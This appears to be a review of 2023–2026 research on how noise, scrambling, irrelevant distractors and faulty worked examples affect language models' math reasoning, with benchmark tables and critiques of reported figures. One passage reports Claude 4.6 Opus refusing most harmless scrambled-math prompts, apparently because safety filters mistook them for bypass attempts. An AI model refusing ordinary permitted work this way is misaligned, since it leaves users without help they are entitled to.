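Ul Abedin and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to check that the meaning had survived, and the noisy questions scored 100% similarity to the originals. The score didn't change even with one punctuation mark for every two words, so it can't have been measuring readability. A better argument that the meaning survived is that all the words are still there and in order.

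### Scrambled text with instructions for unscrambling it

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, garbled questions much more thoroughly. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, and altered each in 13 ways. Some alterations put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swap words for their opposites, or wrap words in meaningless symbols. Others weave two problems together by line, word or letter, and the prompt asks for the solution to only one. Others reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. The rest arrange the text in a grid, for example around the edge of a rectangle or up and down successive columns.

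Each alteration applies to the whole question, so the amount of noise cannot be adjusted. The prompt explains the rule in plain English (except for "not not", which needs no explanation) and tells the model to recover the question before solving it. When the rule reverses the letters of each word, for example, "Sara picks 12 apples" becomes "araS skcip 21 selppa", and a model that restores the words but not the number will solve a different problem.

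Golikov and colleagues wrote programs that recovered the original text exactly, which shows that no information was lost. They also required every alteration to be simple enough for a person to undo with pen and paper, but we can't infer from this design rule how often people would make mistakes when decoding a long competition problem by hand.

Averaged over the 13 alterations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open models. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, but this was because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. The score counts refusals and calculation errors equally as failures, so it is a poor measure of Claude's reasoning.

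Accuracy depended heavily on the layout. When the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% and Qwen3 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Golikov and colleagues attribute such failures partly to tokenization. A model normally receives "prime" as one or two tokens, but a vertical layout scatters its letters among those of other words.

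This means the benchmark tests decoding as well as mathematics. Golikov and colleagues maintain that the difficulty stays constant, which is true of the mathematics, but a model must now transcribe the whole problem without error before it can start solving it. Transcription also uses up tokens. Replies were limited to 32,000 tokens, and any that reached the limit counted as wrong, so some models may have run out of tokens rather than failed to understand the problem.

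Golikov and colleagues also put several ordinary, unscrambled problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others before it. In the models whose internal activity they examined, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and their solutions. This leftover attention plausibly caused the errors, though the measurement doesn't prove it. If it did, a model's own correct working can act as noise in whatever it does next.

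### Do more steps make the answer steadier?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to recover from a misread word, but also more chances to build on the mistake. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to settle the matter mathematically.

They represent the question as a vector x and the noise as a small change δ to that vector. The model's internal state after step k is another vector, h_k, computed from the previous state and the question: h_k = f(h_(k−1), x). Their main assumption is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs:

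‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

Here γ limits how much of a disturbance passes from one step to the next, and C limits how much enters from the question at each step. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives an upper bound on ε_K, the difference that the noise makes to the state after K steps:

‖ε_K‖ ≤ [Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)] ‖δ‖

A is the largest possible ratio between the disturbance after the first step and the noise itself. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero, halving at every step when γ = 0.5. The second term levels off at C/(1 − γ), because the model goes back to the noisy question at every step. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra steps shrink the effect of noise but can never remove it. They also use the formula to calculate how much noise an answer can withstand. If the answer survives any disturbance up to size R, it survives noise up to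 R(1 − γ)/C, even in an endless chain.

The formula supports only part of that conclusion. Wang and colleagues start the first step from the same blank state with or without noise, so noise can disturb that step by at most C‖δ‖, and A can't be larger than C. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and A = 1, the bound rises from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875, approaching 2. Under the paper's definitions, the guarantee therefore gets weaker as the chain gets longer. The fall they describe would need a larger A, such as 4, which would take the bound from 3 to 2.5 to 2.25.

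The claim that noise can never be removed has a similar problem, because the actual effect could be zero even if its upper bound stays above zero. The theorem does establish that the disturbance can't grow without limit, provided γ is below 1.

Even this depends on continuity, which is a strong assumption for written chains. A model selects each word in turn, so a tiny change in probabilities can turn "plus" into "minus".

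Wang and colleagues prove a more specific result for linear self-attention, a single-layer simplification of the transformer that leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. This model tolerates less noise as the vectors for the question and the internal state get larger. In an appendix, they derive a similar formula for one attention layer with the softmax restored. They discuss the other parts of a real transformer, such as its normalisation and feed-forward layers, only informally.

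In the accompanying experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the instructions around each question, with 11 to 29 versions per model and dataset, but kept the question itself fixed and used no typing errors. They measured the fluctuation in the answers as their entropy divided by its maximum. If four prompts produce the answers 20, 20, 20 and 15, the entropy is 0.81, the maximum is log₂ 4 = 2, and the fluctuation is 0.41. Identical answers score 0 even if they are all wrong.

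Besides MATH, the experiments used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option exam questions from 14 fields, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The table gives the fluctuation, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.475 (14.2%) | 0.622 (11.2%) | 0.509 (17.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 (45.8%) | 0.350 (41.0%) | 0.467 (26.6%) |
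| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.158 (64.8%) | 0.292 (44.8%) | 0.371 (28.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.097 (77.2%) | 0.162 (46.9%) | 0.214 (37.3%) |

More accurate models gave steadier answers in nearly every comparison. Answers generally fluctuated more on the two multiple-choice sets than on MATH, perhaps because a small shift in probability can switch the chosen option. Across all questions, answers tended to fluctuate more when the prompts differed more (a correlation of 0.62). Fluctuation also correlated fairly clearly with the size of the question vector (0.51), but only weakly with the size of the internal state (0.23).

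Fluctuation also tended to fall as chains got longer, and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues told the models to reason in exactly K steps, with K from 1 to 16, but the models didn't always produce that number, so the analysis uses the number of steps they actually wrote. That number depends on the model and the question as well as the instruction, so longer chains in the pooled results may look steadier partly because better models wrote them. The pattern is still useful evidence about real models, but it doesn't fix the problem in the derivation.

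### Rewriting the question first

If noise enters every time a model returns to the question, cleaning up the question before the reasoning starts is an obvious remedy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, tested this on grade-school problems altered to resemble real users' messy messages. The noise hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models. Zhang and colleagues then had models refine each question before solving it, by filtering out irrelevant details and restructuring the key points. Given "Sara piks 12 aples on Munday", a model would first write "Sara picks 12 apples on Monday" and then solve the problem.

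Prompting a model to rewrite the question improved results by 2–12%. Fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples, improved them by 4–13%, and reinforcement learning by 3–25%. The ranges overlap, so training doesn't always beat a simple instruction. Training can improve a model's arithmetic as well as its rewriting, so the fairest comparison is with a copy of the model trained for just as long on the same problems without the rewriting step.

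Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Noise, More Voice*, apply a related idea during reinforcement learning by removing interfering tokens from prompts. They report a speedup of more than 1.6 times and an average gain of 3.88% over GRPO, a standard training method.

When a model rewrites a question, it can remove information it needs. Suppose Sara has 20 apples, five of them small, and the question is how many are not small. If the rewrite leaves out the five small apples as irrelevant, the model will answer 20 instead of 15, even if every later step is correct for the rewritten question. If the rewritten question appears in the chain, a reader can easily find the mistake by comparing the two versions.

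## Irrelevant facts added to the question

Adding an irrelevant fact to a question tests whether the model can tell which quantities matter. Unlike a misspelling, the added fact leaves the information the model needs intact. The chain of thought often shows when the model has chosen the wrong quantity, but in the first tests researchers graded only the final answer.

### One added sentence: GSM-IC

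Most later work builds on GSM-IC, short for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context, from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K's training portion and inserted one sentence just before each question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence is about Jeanne's neighbour, who rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. (The 8 happens to be the right answer, so a model that simply copied it would score a point.)

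The irrelevant sentences came from templates with three adjustable features. The topic could be close to the problem's or far from it, such as somebody's shoe size. The person could be linked to a character, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or be a stranger, such as Ada. The number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. The combinations produced 58,052 questions, and Shi and colleagues tested models on a sample of 4,000.

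Given one worked example, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. The table shows how accuracy varied with the features of that sentence for this model and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the problem's topic | 63.1% | 63.3% |
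| Off topic | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Person linked to a character | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Stranger | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Number far outside the range | 74.6% | 69.6% |

The topic mattered most for both models. Linking the person to a character lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 8 points but made no clear difference to text-davinci-003's. The size of the number mattered little for either model.

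The overall drop of 22.6 points probably overstates the effect of the distractors. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the same prompt scored 60.3% on an unselected set of GSM8K problems. The 95% score therefore probably includes problems that the model solves only some of the time, and almost any change to the text would have made it fail a few of those. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences avoids this bias because both kinds were added to the same 100 problems.

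A distractor can also lead to a wrong answer when the model doesn't use it in the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and wants enough for a year, which costs $48. An added sentence says that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model copied the whole story into its chain, then multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the 10, but it also didn't account for each bar lasting two months. With least-to-most prompting, which has the model split the question into smaller ones first, it used the 10 and answered $960.

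Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved no matter which irrelevant sentence they added, and code-davinci-002 managed this for just 6%. This measure is very strict because the sample has about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only about 13% of the problems.

Sampling several chains recovered most of the lost accuracy. Self-consistency has the model write 20 chains for each question, with some randomness, and uses the most common final answer. This raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%, against 96% on the original problems, so the gap shrank from 22.6 points to about 8. For 99.7% of the questions, at least one of the 20 chains reached the right answer, so the model could evidently solve nearly all of these problems with the distractor present, though not consistently.

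Remedies that need less computation recovered less of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77.8% with the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", to 76.8% with a worked example that contained a distractor (Liz's four peaches, in a question about apples), and to 78.1% with both. Neither remedy caused a clear loss on ordinary GSM8K problems. Using four worked examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on the longer problems with distractors.

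### Clauses that look relevant: GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp by adding irrelevant clauses to the templates behind GSM-Symbolic. These clauses describe the things the question asks about, so they are harder to dismiss than a stranger's shoe size. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

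| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The widely cited 65% drop is for Phi-3 mini and is measured in percentage points from its GSM8K score. GSM-Symbolic is the better baseline because it uses the same templates as GSM-NoOp, and the drop from that baseline is slightly smaller. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

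One objection is that some of the added clauses can reasonably be read as relevant. In one question, sourdough loaves cost $9, muffins cost $3, and we buy ten of each. The task is to work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. A donated loaf still costs $9, so $60 is the better answer. However, the word "if" makes the donation look like a condition, and a careful reader might think the question is about the items left over.

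Other mistakes are harder to attribute to ambiguity. One question gives the current prices of the school supplies Liam buys and asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. In its chain of thought, o1-preview wrote that it would calculate last year's prices, subtracted 10%, and gave $261.90 as the amount to pay now. The kiwi question is even less ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore probably explains only some of the drop, and testing people on the same questions would help to show how much.

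Mirzadeh and colleagues see the drops as further evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The errors fit that description, and the paper reports, for example, that models often turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication. But nearly every number in an ordinary school problem is needed, so expecting to use them all usually works. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, less accurate. A model's failure on these questions shows that it selects facts badly, which is a narrower finding than that it cannot reason.

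Worked examples helped less on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, with different numbers and no distractor, so that the model could have copied the method. The scores of several models, including Llama 3 8B, hardly changed. Eight examples from other GSM-NoOp questions, whose solutions ignored the distractor, did not help Llama 3 8B either, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them. However, some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved markedly when given the solved versions of the same question. Models may learn to skip GSM-IC's irrelevant sentences more easily because these come from a small set of templates and always appear just before the question.

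### Grading the steps as well as the answer: GSM-DC

A model could get the kiwi question wrong by using the irrelevant detail about small kiwis or by adding incorrectly, and it's often impossible to tell which from the final number alone. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), a benchmark of problems for which a program can check the model's chain of thought.

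A program first generates a dependency graph and finds a solution path, which lists the quantities needed for the answer, each after those it depends on. It then turns leftover quantities into distractors. A distractor may depend on a quantity in the solution path, but nothing in the path depends on a distractor, so the answer stays the same. The program then uses templates to turn the graph's arrows into sentences and shuffles them.

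In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many meat markets does the Arts Campus have? One distractor is that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets, a number unrelated to any other quantity in the problem. Another is that the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus equals the sum of the three quantities in the solution, which a model could calculate correctly but doesn't need.

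In ordinary arithmetic, the steps are 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5 (arithmetic modulo 5), so the correct answer is 1. Yang and colleagues chose modulo 5 to avoid errors from calculating with large numbers.

The program gives each reply three scores, each of them either 0 or 1:

- **Step accuracy** is 1 if every equation in the chain is correct and every step uses only quantities that the chain has already defined.
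- **Path accuracy** is 1 if the chain includes every dependency the solution needs and no extra quantities. Wrong arithmetic doesn't matter.
- **Answer accuracy** is 1 if the final answer is correct.

GPT-4o-mini's answer to a problem about zoo animals shows how the scores can differ. The model chose the right quantities in the right order, so it received credit for path accuracy. But it then made an arithmetic error unrelated to the distractors, calculating 3 - 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4, and lost credit for both step accuracy and answer accuracy.

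Step accuracy is close to validity as defined earlier, but a valid chain can still fail it. Suppose a model notes that the Engineering Campus has 4 supermarkets, never uses the number, and solves the problem correctly. Its steps still lead from the question to the answer, but the chain fails on path accuracy because it includes the extra quantity. It presumably fails on step accuracy too, since Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as the looser of the two chain scores. A long chain that considers a distractor and explicitly rejects it could fail for the same reason.

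#### What happened as distractors increased

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition. At five steps, going from 1 distractor to 15 cut Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Both drops are very unlikely to be due to chance at that sample size. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's decline as steeper. Both models lost 24 points, but that was nearly all of GPT-4.1's accuracy and a little over half of Grok-3-Beta's.

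Path accuracy fell as well, so the distractors affected which quantities the models used. A separate experiment suggests that they also disturb the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues trained a small model only on problems without distractors. On problems with distractors, it followed the right path 41.3% of the time but got all the steps right only 35.9% of the time, so about 13% of its chains with the right path contained an arithmetic error. For a model trained on problems with distractors, that figure was about 2%.

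To summarise how errors grow, Yang and colleagues fitted a power law:

E ∝ m^δ

Here E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors, and the exponent δ measures how sensitive the model is to additional distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the reported δ is about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. Doubling the number of distractors multiplies the error rate by 2^δ, which is 1.08 at two steps and 1.40 at five. Going from 1 distractor to 15 multiplies the error rate by 15^δ, which is 1.35 at two steps and 3.77 at five.

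The exponent at five steps, δ = 0.49, doesn't match the step accuracies. It implies that the error rate grows 3.77 times as high from 1 distractor to 15. Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy with one distractor was 43%, so its error rate would have to rise from 57% to 215%, which is impossible. It rose to 81%, only 1.42 times as high, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 74% to 98%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.10. The 0.49 may come from a different accuracy measure or from only part of the range. Either way, it can't predict how step errors grow from 1 distractor to 15, and it is poor support for the claim that distractors do more harm in longer problems. Yang and colleagues also base that claim on the shape of their accuracy curves.

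Even with the right exponent, a power law can't describe the error rate for every number of distractors. It predicts no errors when there are no distractors, although models make mistakes on clean problems, and it eventually predicts an error rate above 100% as distractors accumulate. It could be a useful description only between 1 and 15 distractors.

#### Why answer accuracy fell less

Answer accuracy stayed higher than the other two scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format, which the models learned from five worked examples in the prompt. A fixed format makes the final answer easy to find but doesn't explain why the answer is so often correct when the steps are wrong.

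A better explanation is that modular arithmetic leaves only five possible answers, so a model that guesses at random after a faulty chain is right a fifth of the time. GPT-4.1 had 2% step accuracy on five-step problems with 15 distractors, and guessing on all the remaining problems would have given it an answer accuracy of about 22%.

An error in a chain may also have no effect on the answer. One solution that Yang and colleagues print takes more than ten steps to reach a value of 1, then multiplies it by 0, so the answer is 0 regardless of any earlier errors. Since a single wrong equation reduces a chain's step accuracy to zero, a mistake in a quantity that the answer doesn't depend on lowers the score as much as a mistake in one that it does.

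#### The effect of the modulus and the format

Even the scores with one distractor are surprisingly low. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, solved 95% of ordinary GSM8K questions, many of which need several steps. A single irrelevant fact can hardly explain GPT-4.1's 26% on five-step problems with numbers from 0 to 4. Yang and colleagues included worked examples partly because, they say, the models struggled with modular arithmetic. The problems also have odd wording and special conventions, such as treating anything the question doesn't mention as zero. The grading program also requires a chain in the prescribed format, so a correct solution in another format might fail.

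The published results do not show how many points each of these features takes off the score, because Yang and colleagues did not run the same problems with ordinary arithmetic or a free format. But the modulus and the format were the same at every number of distractors, so they lower all the scores but are unlikely to explain most of the drop as distractors are added. GSM-DC is therefore much better evidence that adding distractors makes models write fewer valid chains than it is of how often models write valid chains in general.

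### Reasoning models in 2026

Longer chains give a model more chances to recognise a distractor and drop it. In *†DAGGER* (2026), Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar tested how much this helps on school problems in Bangla. Their benchmark, DistractMath-BN, has 3,685 altered problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each. In the problem about Sara's apples, the three kinds of distractor might be a fact about a related person (her brother picked 9 apples), a fact about an unrelated property (each apple weighs 150 grams), and an event with no effect (she planned to pick 6 more on Wednesday but stayed at home).

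The reasoning models were Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion version fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on one set of problems and from 81.1% to 66.9% on the other. Across both sizes and both sets, the losses ranged from 14.2 to 19.9 points. Gemma 3 12B, which reasoned in ordinary short chains, lost about 23 points on each set, and the largest loss among the standard models was 40.7 points.

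Reasoning therefore helped, but the Qwen 3 models used about 3,130 tokens per problem, roughly five times as many as the standard models. Distractors accounted for part of this. On the first set, Qwen 3 8B wrote an average of 2,074 tokens for the original problems and 3,662 for the altered ones. Replies were limited to 7,168 tokens, so some chains may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

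Added facts about related people caused the most errors, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the model. This agrees with the GSM-IC finding that on-topic sentences distract models more. GPT-4.1 checked that each addition left the answer unchanged, and one native Bangla speaker reviewed the altered problems. But GPT-4.1 solved only about 65% of these problems when Al Nazi and colleagues tested it with chain-of-thought prompting, so the quality of the benchmark depends heavily on the one human reviewer.

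#### NoisyBench and the 80% drop

Outside mathematics, the irrelevant material is often a whole document or an old conversation. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with NoisyBench, which combines 11 existing datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble useful material for that question.

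The abstract reports drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure is the relative drop for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The model's score on retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and this one result pulls the average down. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

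Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38.3% with hard negatives, but the loss varied widely by task. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, its score dropped from 84.0% to 33.0%. On the 2025 AIME problems, it dropped only from 87.7% to 83.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 93.0% to 90.0%. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the answer to a question about documents depends on which document the model relies on. If some of the generated passages contradict the correct document, they are misleading evidence and not just irrelevant facts. However, hard negatives can also cause large losses in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same AIME problems fell from 76.0% to 41.4%.

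Random material had smaller effects. A random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 9.0%, and a random chat history lowered it by 19.6%.

#### Longer chains and misplaced attention

In NoisyBench, models wrote longer chains and got fewer answers right as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer chains, so the models were probably using the extra tokens to work out whether a similar-looking passage mattered. Lee and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, meaning that more reasoning makes results worse. But a confusing distractor could also lengthen the chain and cause the error independently. To show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, they would need to vary the length of the chain while keeping the question and distractor the same.

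Lee and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. They added misleading details to simple arithmetic questions. For example, a question about owning a cat and a dog also gave a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. Strong attention to the tokens of these details was far more common when Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

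We would expect this if the model were using the distractor in its reasoning, but attention is ambiguous evidence. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a model has to attend to a sentence to reject it. A particularly tempting distractor might also attract attention and produce errors through separate routes. A stronger test would suppress attention to the distractor and check whether the answer changes.

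### Training models to ignore distractors

No instruction in the newer tests worked as well as the one that helped on GSM-IC. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt designed to help models find relevant material in a large collection. With hard negatives, it raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 24.6 to 25.0, and it made results worse in some other settings. Methods that repeatedly rewrite or reorganise the context did little better, because the model doing the rewriting was also distractible and sometimes removed information needed for the task.

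Fine-tuning on problems with distractors has had mixed results. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) introduced ProbleMathic, a dataset of paired problems in which one of each pair contains irrelevant numbers. The training solutions identify the irrelevant quantity and ignore it, for instance by noting that the volume of a shelter doesn't matter for the calculation. Models did about 26% worse in relative terms on the problems with added numbers, and fine-tuning improved their performance on these by about 8%, according to the abstract. On a version of GSM8K with similar additions, the performance of three models dropped by only about 4% on average, although the abstract reports a largest drop of 24%.

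Yang and colleagues got a much larger improvement on GSM-DC. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps and measured its step accuracy on new ones.

| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few distractors | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |

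Training with many distractors removed most of the harm without hurting performance on clean problems. The benefit was small on problems of 16 to 22 steps, which are longer than any in the training set. Yang and colleagues conclude that harder distractors are better for training, but the middle row, for training with few distractors, is odd. That setting adds no distractors to problems of 11 steps or more, so its training set was quite similar to the clean one, yet the model did almost 15 points worse on clean problems. Distractors alone probably don't explain that gap, and repeated training runs would show whether it is due to chance.

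Searching among possible next steps further improved results on longer problems. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to score partial chains, marking the first error and every step after it as bad. The main model then proposed several versions of each step, and the search continued only from the best-scoring ones. This raised the results of the model trained on many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer problems and from 78.0% to 79.5% on problems of familiar length.

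Models may have succeeded in GSM-DC partly because its training and test problems share templates, vocabulary and format. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a broad set of noisy examples, its average NoisyBench score with hard negatives fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the model already had.

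Reinforcement learning worked better, and rewarding only correct answers raised the same average to 31.5. Lee and colleagues then added what they call a rationale-aware reward, which the model earned by quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information between special tags in its chain. A judge model compared the tagged text with a reference text. Adding this reward raised the average to 33.4. A larger Qwen3 model averaged 41.6 with no extra training, 42.3 with the answer reward alone and 44.4 with both rewards. The proportion of chains misled by the distractor also fell during training. A model could learn to quote the right passage without using it, but the higher accuracy suggests that the model relied at least partly on what it quoted.

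*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on distractions that it writes itself. The same weights are used to write misleading hints and to solve problems that contain them. The reward for a hint is how much it lowers the success rate. If the model solves a problem in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and in 3 of 8 with it, the reward is 7/8 - 3/8 = 0.5. The reward is almost zero if the model can't solve the problem even without the hint. As the model learns to resist one kind of hint, it has to write another kind to keep being rewarded. This training worked better than using a fixed set of hints, even when a stronger model had written them.

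After this training, Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% for a standard method with the same training budget. Irrelevant additions to a general-knowledge test lowered the original model's score by 9.4 points and the trained model's by 4.9, but on GSMIR, a set of mathematical word problems with irrelevant information, both models lost about 3 points. The hints are plausible but misleading mathematics, so learning to resist them may not transfer to unrelated facts such as shoe sizes. Hints from the trained model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points.

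In †DAGGER, a method from Al Nazi and colleagues, the model writes a dependency graph instead of ordinary sentences and labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. Gemma 3 12B was trained to do this on about 6,000 problems without added distractors. When distractors were added, its accuracy fell by 12.0 and 14.4 points on the two sets in DistractMath-BN, compared with about 23 points when it used ordinary chains of thought. With †DAGGER, it averaged 69.4% across all the original and altered problems, using 359 tokens per problem. Qwen 3 8B averaged 71.4%, using about 3,130.

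The labels themselves seem to help. On one set of altered problems, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 65.4% when trained with them and 60.4% when trained without them, while the two versions scored almost the same on the original problems. The 4-billion-parameter model benefited much less and still lost 23 to 27 points after the full training. This format lets a reader see which facts the model used, and because the program computes the answer from the graph, the answer does come from the written steps. The graph does not record how the model selected the relevant facts.

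## Errors in the worked examples and in the chain itself

Even when the question is clean, the worked examples may contain errors. People often take these examples from online forums or generate them with other models. The first half of the model's own chain may also contain errors, for example after a search tool has returned nonsense. In both cases, the model uses the wrong steps as a guide to what to write next.

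### Faulty steps beside correct answers: NoRa

*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoRa (Noisy Rationales), a set of 26,391 questions with noisy worked examples. The question and answer in each example are correct, and only the steps between them contain noise. The noise consists of added thoughts that are either irrelevant (true but useless, such as a remark in the middle of a sum that the Earth has five oceans) or inaccurate (about the problem but wrong). The number of added thoughts is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 times the number of original steps. Arithmetic examples have eight original steps, so they gain two, four or six thoughts.

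Two of the five subsets test addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. One worked example adds 86 and 57. The right-hand digits give 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10, which is one nine with 4 left over, so the last digit is 4 and 1 carries. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which is one nine with 5 left over, so the answer is 154.

In the noisy version, the line "13 + 8 = 21" immediately follows 6 + 7 = 13, and "5 + 9 = 14" appears near the end. The chain never uses either result and still arrives at 154. Both sums are correct in base 10 and wrong only in base 9, so the example teaches an unnecessary step rather than false arithmetic. Suppose a model copies that step when it adds 62 and 58. It gets 2 + 8 = 10, adds another 8 to make 18, finds that 18 is exactly two nines, and writes 0 as the last digit of an answer that should be 131.

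Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples per prompt and ran 300 questions from each subset five times. The noisy columns show results at the highest noise ratio.

| Task | No examples | Clean examples | Irrelevant thoughts | Inaccurate thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Commands into moves, same length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
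| Commands into moves, longer | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

The task that Zhou and colleagues call "commonsense" asks about family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is. It is unrelated to CommonsenseQA.

On base-9 addition, accuracy was 6.0% with three examples containing the most inaccurate thoughts and 7.2% with no examples, a difference too small to mean much. On family relations, such examples were clearly worse than none. Going from one clean example to three raised base-9 accuracy from 24.8% to 46.4%, while going from one badly inaccurate example to three lowered it from 11.3% to 6.0%.

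The model seems to have learned the faulty procedure rather than merely become confused. When Zhou and colleagues swapped whole, correct chains between examples, so that each question was paired with the working for a different one, base-9 accuracy was still 34.5%. A newer experiment in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also suggests this. Models had to infer a rule from several examples, one of which followed a different rule. On one task, when the conflicting example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

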